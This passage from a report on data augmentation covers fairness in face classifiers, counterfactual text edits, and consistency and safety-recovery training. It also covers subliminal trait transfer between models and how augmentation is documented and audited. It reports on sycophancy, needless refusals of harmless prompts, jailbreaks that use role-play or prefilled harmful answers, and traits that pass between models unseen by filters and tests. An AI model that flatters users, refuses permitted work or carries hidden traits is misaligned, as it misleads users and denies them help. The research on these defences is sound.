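Their augmentation method, ConfiG, uses disagreement between the two models to find faces that the student has not learned to classify. It first has a diffusion model turn a training photograph into the opposite class, such as a woman into a man. It then adjusts the generated image $x$ to reduce

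$$f_y(x)^2+\big(1-t_y(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_y(x)$ and $t_y(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the intended class $y$. If the picture shows an old, grey-haired man, the student might give "male" 0.9 and the teacher 0.95, for a total of about 0.81. If it shows a young, blond man, the student might give 0.2 and the teacher still 0.95, for a total of about 0.04. The search stops below 0.05, or after ten steps. During training, a generated image replaces a real one half the time.

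These are some of the results, averaged over six training runs, with the standard deviation after the ±. "Strong crops" have the same 8% limit as on ImageNet. Diff-II is another way of generating images with a diffusion model.

| Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, slight crops | 93.98 | 53.44 ± 8.12 |
| Real photographs, strong crops and mirror images | 97.17 | 69.97 ± 7.19 |
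| The same, with AutoAugment | 97.82 | 72.22 ± 3.76 |
| The same, with mixup instead | 97.66 | 74.35 ± 8.53 |
| Slight crops, with Diff-II images | 95.08 | 64.96 ± 7.62 |
| Slight crops, with ConfiG images | 97.76 | 88.15 ± 2.10 |
| Strong crops and mirror images, with ConfiG images | 98.42 | 90.98 ± 1.40 |

Strong crops and mirror images raised worst-group accuracy by 16.5 points, although strong crops had harmed some ImageNet classes. The gain may have come about because small crops often leave out the hair, so the student model has to learn from the rest of the face. The table also shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. The mixup model and the model trained with slight crops and ConfiG images differ by 0.1 points on average but by almost 14 points on the worst group.

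More generated data did not always help. When Popp and colleagues raised the share of Diff-II images from half to three quarters, average accuracy rose from 95.08% to 95.27%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 64.96% to 57.01%.

ConfiG also depends on a teacher that is fairer than the student. With a weaker teacher, whose worst-group accuracy was 75.7%, ConfiG raised the student's from 38.4% to only 67.7%. If the teacher predicted sex from hair colour, as the student did, the two would seldom disagree about blond men, so the search would find few useful images.

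The experiment is good evidence that augmentation can narrow a gap caused by missing groups, but few real training sets are this skewed. It also covered only sex, age and hair colour, so a developer can't infer from it how the same methods would affect people with different skin tones or patients scanned at different hospitals.

### Correlations in generated images

Traits that nobody thought to label can mislead a model. One of ConfiG's generated images shows a male face with eye makeup and a wide smile. Popp and colleagues selected their training photographs by sex, age and hair colour, and they believe they unknowingly selected for makeup and smiles as well. The young blond women in the photographs probably wore more makeup and smiled more than the old men, so the student learned to treat both traits as signs of a woman.

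In this case the unwanted correlation came from the choice of real photographs, and the generated image revealed it. Training on that image with the label "male" should also weaken the correlation, because the image shows a man with the traits that the student model associates with women.

A generator can also have the opposite effect if it tends to draw a class in a stereotyped way. Suppose a training set has 100 women, 50 of them with makeup, and 100 men, five of them with makeup. A model that labels everyone with makeup "female" and everyone else "male" is right on 145 of the 200 photographs, or 72.5%. If the developer adds 100 generated women, 90 with makeup, and 100 generated men, all without, the same rule is right on 335 of the 400 images, or about 84%. Training then favors the rule more than before, even though it labels every woman without makeup as male.

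The choice of method affects this risk. Popp and colleagues' biased student agreed with the teacher on 99.5% of the faces generated by Diff-II, compared with 20% of those generated by ConfiG. This suggests that most of the Diff-II faces repeated combinations of traits that the student could already classify. Another method, ActGen, searches for images that the student misclassifies but doesn't use the teacher to check that the intended class is still correct. Popp and colleagues warn that it may therefore change the person's sex instead of the hair or age and leave the image mislabeled.

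A generator optimised for average performance can ignore a few classes altogether if that helps enough of the others. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hu and Li as evidence that augmentation learned in this way makes a model more biased.

### Checks that reveal the harm

To find these effects, a developer must train at least two models that differ only in their augmentation and compare them class by class and group by group. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing false positives as well as false negatives. In the invented example, false negatives show that the model misses more wheels, but only false positives show that the car class should get a different augmentation policy. Training a third model without the augmentation would show its full effect.

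Before training, a developer can run a check that takes less compute. The affinity score of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measures an ordinary model's change in accuracy on altered images, and the developer can calculate it for each class and look at the wrong answers. If the ordinary model labels many cropped cars "wheel", training on those crops is likely to make the new model worse at recognizing wheels.

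The test set must contain the groups that augmentation might harm. Of the 2,351 test faces on which Popp and colleagues' student and teacher disagreed, only 95 belonged to the two groups in the training set. If the test photographs had been as skewed as the training photographs, the student would have looked almost as good as the teacher. Looking through individual mistakes can also help, because developers can't compare groups by a trait such as makeup until somebody notices it.

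One training run per model is not enough. If each model has $n$ runs, and the standard deviations of their results are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. ConfiG raised worst-group accuracy by 34.7 points with a standard error of 3.4, a clear gain. Raising the share of Diff-II images lowered worst-group accuracy by about 8 points with a standard error of 4.1, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When Popp and colleagues added Diff-II images to training with mixup, average accuracy rose by 0.03 points and worst-group accuracy fell by 1.9. That looks like the pattern in the invented table, but the standard error was again 4.1, so it is weak evidence of harm. They generated the images only once per method, so these standard errors leave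 out variation between batches of generated images.

More training runs can't make up for a small test group. In a group of 40 people, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% means four more mistakes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits with one fixed threshold often mistake noise for unfairness in small groups defined by several traits, such as sex and age, while missing real differences in large groups. He recommends statistical tests suited to each group's size, which also show when a group is too small for any conclusion. The developer then needs more test data from that group before claiming that augmentation didn't harm it.

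## What does augmentation do to the behaviour of language models?

Augmentation can make language models less reliant on misleading words, less likely to agree with a user's mistakes and harder to talk out of a refusal. It can also make them refuse harmless requests. When another model generates the training text, that model can pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the text.

Text is harder to alter safely than images because changing one word can change the label. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence says that a lady's two children are eating pizza, it implies "The two children are eating something". Changing "two" to "three" in the second sentence makes it a contradiction.

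Developers can instead paraphrase whole sentences or back-translate them, which means translating them into another language and back. Back-translation usually changes the wording but not the meaning. For example, "The film drags badly" might come back as "The film is terribly slow", which is still negative. Joshi and He (2021) note in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-preserving edits like these help a model that reacts too strongly to small changes. A model that reacts too weakly, and misses the difference between "two" and "three", needs examples in which a small edit changes the label.

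### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write counterfactual examples. Each worker edited a film review to reverse its verdict, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and 3 stars out of 10 became 8. The model then trains on both the original and edited reviews, with opposite labels.

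When workers reverse a review's sentiment but leave misleading clues in place, those clues stop predicting the sentiment. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. A model that answers "negative" whenever it sees the word is right 80% of the time. Reversing all 100 reviews adds 80 positive and 20 negative ones that still contain "horror", so the combined set has 100 of each and the word no longer helps the model predict sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple models had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive, and that training on both versions of the reviews broke these associations.

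The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two models trained either on about 3,400 original reviews or on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The models are a support vector machine, a simple classifier based on word counts, and BERT, an early pretrained language model.

| Model and training data | Original film reviews | Revised film reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
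|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Word counts, originals and revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and revisions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are the best evidence of robustness, because nobody had edited those texts. Both models improved on all three and lost less than 2 points on ordinary film reviews. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision.

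### Gains limited to the edited words

Joshi and He found a weakness in this approach. If workers always turn an implication into a contradiction by changing the verb, the numbers stay the same in both versions. The model then learns to ignore numbers, just as it learned to ignore "horror", even though changing a number can change the correct answer.

They worked out when this does more harm than good in a simplified linear model. The useful clues have a total squared strength of 1, the misleading clues are equally strong, and the workers edit only a part $s$ of the useful ones. On test data where the misleading clues no longer predict the label, the augmented model has a larger error than the ordinary one if

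$$s<\frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6}\approx 0.77$$

In this idealised case, workers who edit half of the useful clues leave the model worse off than if they had edited none.

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 inference examples at a time. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on test sets that each contain one kind of edit:

| Training examples | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed quantities | Negation |
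|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Half edited by inserting words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Half edited by replacing words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |

Training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind but reduced it on the other three. Replacing whole phrases, a broader category of edit, carried over better. The edited data also strengthened a misleading clue, since sentences with words such as "not" were contradictions even more often than in the original data. On a test where that clue is wrong, the model trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training.

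*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary inference data. Augmentation may have worked better for film reviews because reversing a whole review takes many different edits, while a short sentence often needs only one changed word, so more varied edits might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings this worked better than using hand-edited reviews.

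### Consistency under flattery and pressure

Developers can also alter prompts to change how a chatbot treats its users. Chatbots often show sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They may also answer a harmful request that they would normally refuse if the user surrounds it with role-play or other distracting text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested consistency training against both problems. The simpler version works as follows:

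1. Give the model a plain prompt that it handles well, such as a multiple-choice question, and store its answer.
2. Add text that should make no difference, such as the user saying that they prefer a wrong option.
3. Train the model to give the stored answer to the altered prompt.

The stored answer serves as the label, so no person has to write one. AugMix's disagreement term has a similar purpose for images.

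The second version compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. If $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at position $t$ and layer $l$, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{t,l}(\text{altered prompt})-h^{\text{old}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where "old" refers to the model before this training. The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

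Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the Gemini results in per cent. The researchers trained separate models for sycophancy (the first two columns of figures) and for harmful requests (the other three). The last row uses answers from an older model instead of Gemini's own.

| Training | Resisted a wrong suggestion | General knowledge | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered, first test | Harmless requests answered, second test |
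|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Consistent answers | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Consistent activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Older model's answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

Training for consistent answers with at most about 1,330 examples nearly eliminated harmful answers on this test. Gemini was already fairly resistant to wrong suggestions, so it had little room to improve. The small Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 62.1% to 74.0% without a loss of general knowledge.

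The main side effect was needless refusals. The second harmless test has 105 prompts, so the fall from 98.1% to 73.1% means about 26 more refusals. These prompts look harmful but are harmless, and ordinary users would rarely write anything like them. The usual remedy is to include examples of such prompts with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues expect this would reduce the refusals but did not test it.

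Which model writes the answers also matters. When answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced Gemini's own in the sycophancy training, general knowledge scores fell by 24 points. For harmful requests, however, answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash led to fewer needless refusals than Gemini 2.5 Flash's own.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If the model gives a harmful answer to the plain prompt, training makes it give that answer to altered versions of the prompt too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain prompt.

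### Safety-recovery examples

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on those before it, so whether a model refuses a request can depend on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". But when the first few tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the model often completed it.

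Ordinary training data offer little help here, because people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Qi and colleagues made such examples artificially. Each consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. They trained the model to produce the refusal from that point, while a second term kept its answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$ unchanged:

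$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a text. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

Training on only 256 examples, each containing a request, a harmful answer and a refusal, reduced the share of harmful completions from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was given the first five tokens of its answer. When it was given 40 tokens, the share fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also partly protected against a different attack, which searches automatically for text to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Anyone able to fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still undo much of the protection.

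The model remained about as useful on ordinary instructions. A judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But that test wasn't designed to detect needless refusals, so it can't rule out the problem that Irpan and colleagues found.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is an old, small model, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later pursued the same aim by training three models in stages. On average, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer.

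### Subliminal learning

In consistency training, the developer can read the generated answers and see what they teach. That is not always possible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*:

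1. Give one model, the teacher, a standing instruction such as "You love owls".
2. Have it continue thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Training on numbers might itself change a model's favourite animal, so the researchers also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had not been told to favour any animal.

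Students often picked up the teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control sequences, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

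The training had other effects too. Qwen students trained on the animal data gave a proper answer to the favourite-animal question only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control students. Those trained on the politician data refused fewer questions about politicians. Cloud and colleagues had also studied a more serious concern, whether harmful tendencies can pass to a student.

### When the transfer fails

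The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, and Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often than control students did, even though their teachers had favoured those animals.

The method of fine-tuning also matters. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to it. The correction is a product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is called the rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts only 2,000.

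Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

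Both groups therefore found little or no transfer with full fine-tuning on data sets of this size. But Feng and colleagues got transfer from full fine-tuning with far more data, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened transfer. They suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to fit the numbers. Their percentages show how strong the effect can get, since they reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case.

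These results are awkward for developers, who often use such penalties to limit unwanted changes. Adding more varied generated data didn't help either, and in fact strengthened the transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that more data also strengthened the transfer in models that process images and text.

A test can also miss a trait that a model has. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default instruction when they trained a student model on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that instruction and in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other everyday answers.

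### Different models, paraphrases and later generations

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from a different model, OLMo, named OLMo's favourite animals no more often than before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models, and Feng and colleagues also found a little transfer. Generating data with an unrelated model therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it.

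Ordinary prose blocks the transfer of traits between models less reliably than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher's preference passed between different models through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters removed every answer that mentioned the subject. People and language models could often still detect the preference in those answers, so some of this transfer may not be subliminal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports subliminal learning from faithful paraphrases, so even paraphrasing, the most familiar kind of text augmentation, can carry a trait.

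In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student model taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. A developer who tests only for the teacher's known preferences could miss the related trait.

Researchers have begun to develop defences. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a method that limits how far training can move the model's internal activations in the direction associated with a trait. Unlike the general penalties that Feng and colleagues tested, this method greatly reduced transfer while preserving performance on the task. However, the developer has to know which direction to monitor. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that needs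 no prior knowledge of the trait, but it has so far been tested only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA.

### What a system card would need to say

Customers might look for information about generated training data in a system card, where a developer describes a model and its safety tests. To judge the risk of subliminal learning, they would need to know which model generated the text, what instructions it had, whether it shared a starting point with the new model, and how the developer did the fine-tuning. It would not be enough for the developer to say that it had filtered its synthetic data, since the teacher's answers in the owl experiment were also filtered.

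Undisclosed training details have already limited independent research. Meta had not published the full safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so Qi and colleagues could only add their examples to the finished model. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's training procedure and has since withdrawn the service for the models they used, so outsiders can't check whether the original results depended on LoRA.

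## What should a developer record about augmentation, and can outsiders check it?

A developer should record the whole augmentation policy, the software and random seeds used to apply it, any model that generated data, and the results for each class with and without augmentation. Most of this fits in a short file. Outsiders can currently check little of it, because most large AI companies disclose little about their training data and tests on a finished model can't reliably show how its developer trained it.

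### Where the usual documents stop

Developers often describe their work in datasheets and model cards. A datasheet describes a data set, including why its creators made it, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its test results, ideally broken down by group.

A datasheet can cover the 300 stored copies in the brain-scan data set because they are part of that data set. But scans altered afresh at each training step are never stored, so both the datasheet and the model card can omit them. A developer could write an accurate datasheet for the 60 original scans and an accurate model card that names them as the training data. Someone who read both might still not learn that the model had trained almost entirely on altered scans. This can easily happen with a method like *Ctrl-A* (2026), which adjusts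 augmentation during training and uses only altered versions of the original examples.

### The policy as part of the data

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, argue that the augmentation policy is part of the specification of the training data. They define the policy as the exact operations, their parameters, the limits on those parameters and the random seeds. The developer should keep the policy under version control, storing every version and what changed between them, and link each training run to one fixed version. If the policy changes, the developer needs a new record of where the training data came from, even if the original photographs are the same.

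Their reason is that the policy determines the distribution of examples the model learns from, which is $q$ in the augmented loss. Raising the maximum rotation from 10 to 30 degrees changes $q$, much as adding new photographs would. Afdideh and colleagues did not test this claim, but the ImageNet experiments support it, since changing only the crop limit moved the measured accuracy of some classes by more than 20 percentage points.

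Their description of augmentation is too narrow for some methods, though. They treat it as a fixed step that comes before training and doesn't depend on the model, unlike adversarial training. But *Ctrl-A* periodically updates the strengths available for each operation, and ConfiG generates faces on which a student and a teacher model disagree. Besides the starting policy, a developer using methods like these needs a log of the strengths in each phase of training, or copies of the models that guided the generator.

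Afdideh and colleagues point out that when another model writes the training examples, the work of checking for bias shifts from human annotators to that model. For a language model trained on feedback from an AI that follows written principles, they recommend version control for both the principles and that AI. The same should apply to a teacher model's instructions, such as "You love owls", because a record of the number sequences alone would leave them out.

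### What a random seed can reproduce

A seed is the number from which a computer calculates its sequence of "random" choices. *AlbumentationsX* (2026), which describes a software library for altering images, explains that the same policy and seed give the same choices only if the images arrive in the same order. Suppose the first two rotations are 4 and −7 degrees, and the computer applies them to photographs A and B. If B arrives before A next time, the computer will rotate B by 4 degrees and A by −7. The library can avoid this by using a separate seed for each image.

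A full training run also depends on the random state of the training software, how many parallel processes load the data, and whether those processes keep running between passes. The developer needs to record these too, along with the version of the augmentation library.

Even with a complete set of seeds, someone has to rerun the policy to find out what happened to a particular photograph. Alternatively, the library can log which operations it applied to each image and with what settings.

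### An example: road signs

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognise 20 types of British road sign. This is an invented record of the augmentation:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original data | 40,000 labelled photographs, with the version number of the data set |
| Generated data | 4,000 pictures of signs in snow, selected from 5,000; name and version of the generator, its instructions, amount of noise, and rule for selecting pictures |
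| Label check | People checked 400 generated pictures and found 12 wrong labels (3%) |
| Alterations at each step, in order | Rotation by up to 10 degrees, probability 0.5; brightness multiplied by 0.6 to 1.4, probability 0.5; motion blur over 3 to 9 pixels, probability 0.3 |
| Operations ruled out | Mirror images, because "turn left" would become "turn right" |
| Schedule | Same policy for all 60 passes through the data |
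| Seeds | 17, 18 and 19, for three training runs; each also sets the order of the images |
| Software | Versions of the augmentation library, training software and developer's own code; eight loading processes, restarted after each pass |
| Altered or generated share | 84% of the images used in training |
| Overlap with the corruption test | Motion blur, brightness and snow |

The chance that all three operations leave an image unchanged is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%. Original photographs make up 40,000 of the 44,000 images, or about 91%, so unaltered originals account for 0.175 × 0.91, or about 16%, of what the model sees. The remaining 84% is altered, synthetic or both. A developer who reported only that 9% of the data were synthetic would be correct but would leave out most of the alterations.

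A log of every alteration would have 44,000 × 60 = 2.64 million entries. At 100 bytes each, the log would take up about 264 megabytes, far less than the altered images themselves. So a developer can keep track of the altered images without storing them, which may be worth doing if they expect to investigate individual failures.

Because of the overlap, the developer should report the scores on motion blur, brightness and snow separately from those on fog or noise.

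The developer should also record results by class. These invented figures are averages over three training runs with the policy and three without augmentation. The last two columns count images of other signs that the model wrongly gave this label.

| Sign | Test images | Correct without augmentation (%) | Correct with augmentation (%) | Wrongly given this label, without | Wrongly given this label, with |
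|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph limit | 400 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 14 | 30 |
| 50 mph limit | 200 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 12 | 7 |
| Stop | 200 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Other 17 types | 3,200 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 304 | 211 |
| All | 4,000 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 332 | 249 |

Average accuracy rose by about 2 points, but the model now misses 26 of the 200 signs for 50 mph, up from 14, and it wrongly labels more signs "30". Perhaps motion blur makes some 30s look like 50s, so the model learns to label both "30". The developer could test this by training again without the blur. A car that reads a 50 limit as 30 may slow suddenly in fast traffic.

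### Recording the reasons

Apart from the note about mirror images, this record doesn't explain why the developer chose these settings. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people can know what is in a data set without knowing why it is there or how to contest it. He also complains that documentation often turns a messy series of decisions into a tidy story afterwards.

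*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) proposes five documents, modelled on those software engineers write, in which developers record decisions as they make them. The last column of the table below applies each document to the road-sign classifier.

| Document | Questions it answers | Example for the road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | What is the data set for, and what properties should it have? | The model must read signs in snow |
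| Design document | How will the developer meet the requirements, and with what assumptions and trade-offs? | Generated snow, on the assumption that it resembles real snow |
| Implementation diary | What did the developer actually do, why, and what went wrong? | The generator sometimes changed the numbers on signs, so the developer reduced the noise |
| Testing report | Does the data set meet the requirements, and is it safe to use? | Results by class, including the loss on 50 mph signs |
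| Maintenance plan | How will someone find and fix errors and outdated data? | Check the policy again when a new camera arrives |

Each document also has named roles, such as an owner, a reviewer or a maintainer, so that somebody is accountable for the decision to use generated snow. Five documents are a lot for two RandAugment settings, but a developer with a policy that simple could probably fit them all into a page or two.

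Ashmore and colleagues give four criteria that can help decide what the testing report should cover. They want data for safety-critical systems to be relevant to the place of use, complete in the situations they cover, balanced between classes and other features, and accurate. The check of 400 generated pictures tests accuracy. The developer would need real photographs of signs in snow to test relevance. The developer would also check whether the data include snow at night, to test completeness, and whether the generated pictures include the rarer signs, to test balance.

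In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed two unsolved problems with augmentation. One was how to show that synthetic data suit the real setting and don't merely reflect quirks of the simulation. The other was how to create examples of equipment failures, such as a cracked lens, in a way that others can verify. Developers can rarely collect enough real examples safely and cheaply.

A record is easier to trust if it was made before the results were known. *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for models that control robots, fixes a description of the data set before training begins. It then links each saved model to that description, the code version, a fingerprint of the training command and the test results, and it keeps records of failed runs. A developer could also fix the augmentation policy before training, which would make it harder to rewrite the policy after seeing the scores.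 The reasons for choosing a policy are harder to record automatically, so someone still has to write them down when making the choice.

### What developers disclose

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers disclose their augmentation policies. The nearest evidence is about training data in general, which was among the topics companies disclosed least about in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

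The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. Some companies did become less open, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation its training had used, but it did not do so in 2025.

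None of the 100 indicators is specifically about augmentation. Three cover how companies process their data, and one covers the models a new model is derived from, such as a teacher. Two more cover the five largest sources of synthetic data and their purposes. A list of the largest sources can leave out small datasets with large effects. The safety-recovery training of Llama-2-7B-Chat used only 256 examples, which would be very unlikely to rank among a large company's top five sources.

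Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. So customers can't tell whether a model earned a good robustness score on changes it had already seen through augmentation or on new ones.

A company can also publish a disclosure that reveals little. Orr describes a statement that OpenAI published under a California law. It lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. "Synthetic data" could mean paraphrased articles or a teacher model's answers, which carry different risks.

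Some developers may not know enough about their own data to write a good record. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spent two years examining leading developers of generative models. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that the ICO found many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data. A developer who doesn't know whether the originals include people's names or faces can't know whether the altered copies do either. Several of the companies have since improved their practices or promised to.

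The problem also occurs in medicine. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration in which developers left out technical details needed to judge a model's reliability.

### Testing, auditing and retraining

An outsider who has only the finished model can measure its accuracy on each class and under each corruption. They can use these measurements to check the claimed results, but usually can't tell which augmentation policy produced them. For instance, AugMix and Patch Gaussian had almost the same error on ImageNet-C, although they alter images in very different ways.

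An outsider also cannot easily find out whether a developer used a particular photograph. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a given record was in its training data. The paper also mentions tests that try to identify a model's source or family from its behaviour. These might help expose an undisclosed teacher model.

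An auditor with access to the data, code and settings can run the road-sign policy on 1,000 photographs, compare the alterations with the record, and look for signs that no longer match their labels. This takes very little computation and can show whether the policy works as recorded, but not whether the developer used it to train the model on sale.

Retraining provides better evidence. An auditor could repeat all six training runs for the road-sign classifier, but most outsiders could not retrain the largest models. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat even their evaluations, which are far easier to repeat than training.

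A retrained model may also differ from the original even if the developer's record is accurate. In the celebrity-face experiment, worst-group accuracy under some methods had a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. A 5-point mismatch would therefore not show that the record was false, and a small undisclosed change could go unnoticed.

Random checks cost less. Suppose the developer divides a training run into 600 segments and saves the model at the end of each. The auditor picks 20 segments at random, reruns them with the recorded seeds, and compares the results, using about 3% of the original computation. If the developer departed from the declared policy in a share $p$ of the segments, the chance of catching at least one such segment is about

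$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

The auditor has an 88% chance of detecting a departure from the policy if it affected a tenth of the segments, but only an 18% chance if it affected a hundredth. The check works only if an honest rerun closely matches the saved model, so the auditor needs the record's details of seeds, software and loading processes. Akgül and colleagues describe random audits like this as a low-cost complement to cryptographic proofs.

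### Cryptographic proofs

Auditors need access to the data, which a developer may be unwilling or unable to give. Akgül and colleagues designed a system to prove that a language model came from a public starting model, by a declared training procedure and from declared data. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means that it can convince a checker without revealing the data. It has three main parts:

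1. The developer publishes a commitment to the data and how they were processed. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data.
2. For each training step, the developer produces a proof that the update to the model followed the declared rules. A separate procedure lets the checker verify how the system chose the examples.
3. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one certificate.

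The commitment relies on a hash function $H$, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. If four training examples have the fingerprints $h_1$ to $h_4$, the developer can combine them in pairs and publish only the final result:

$$R=H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

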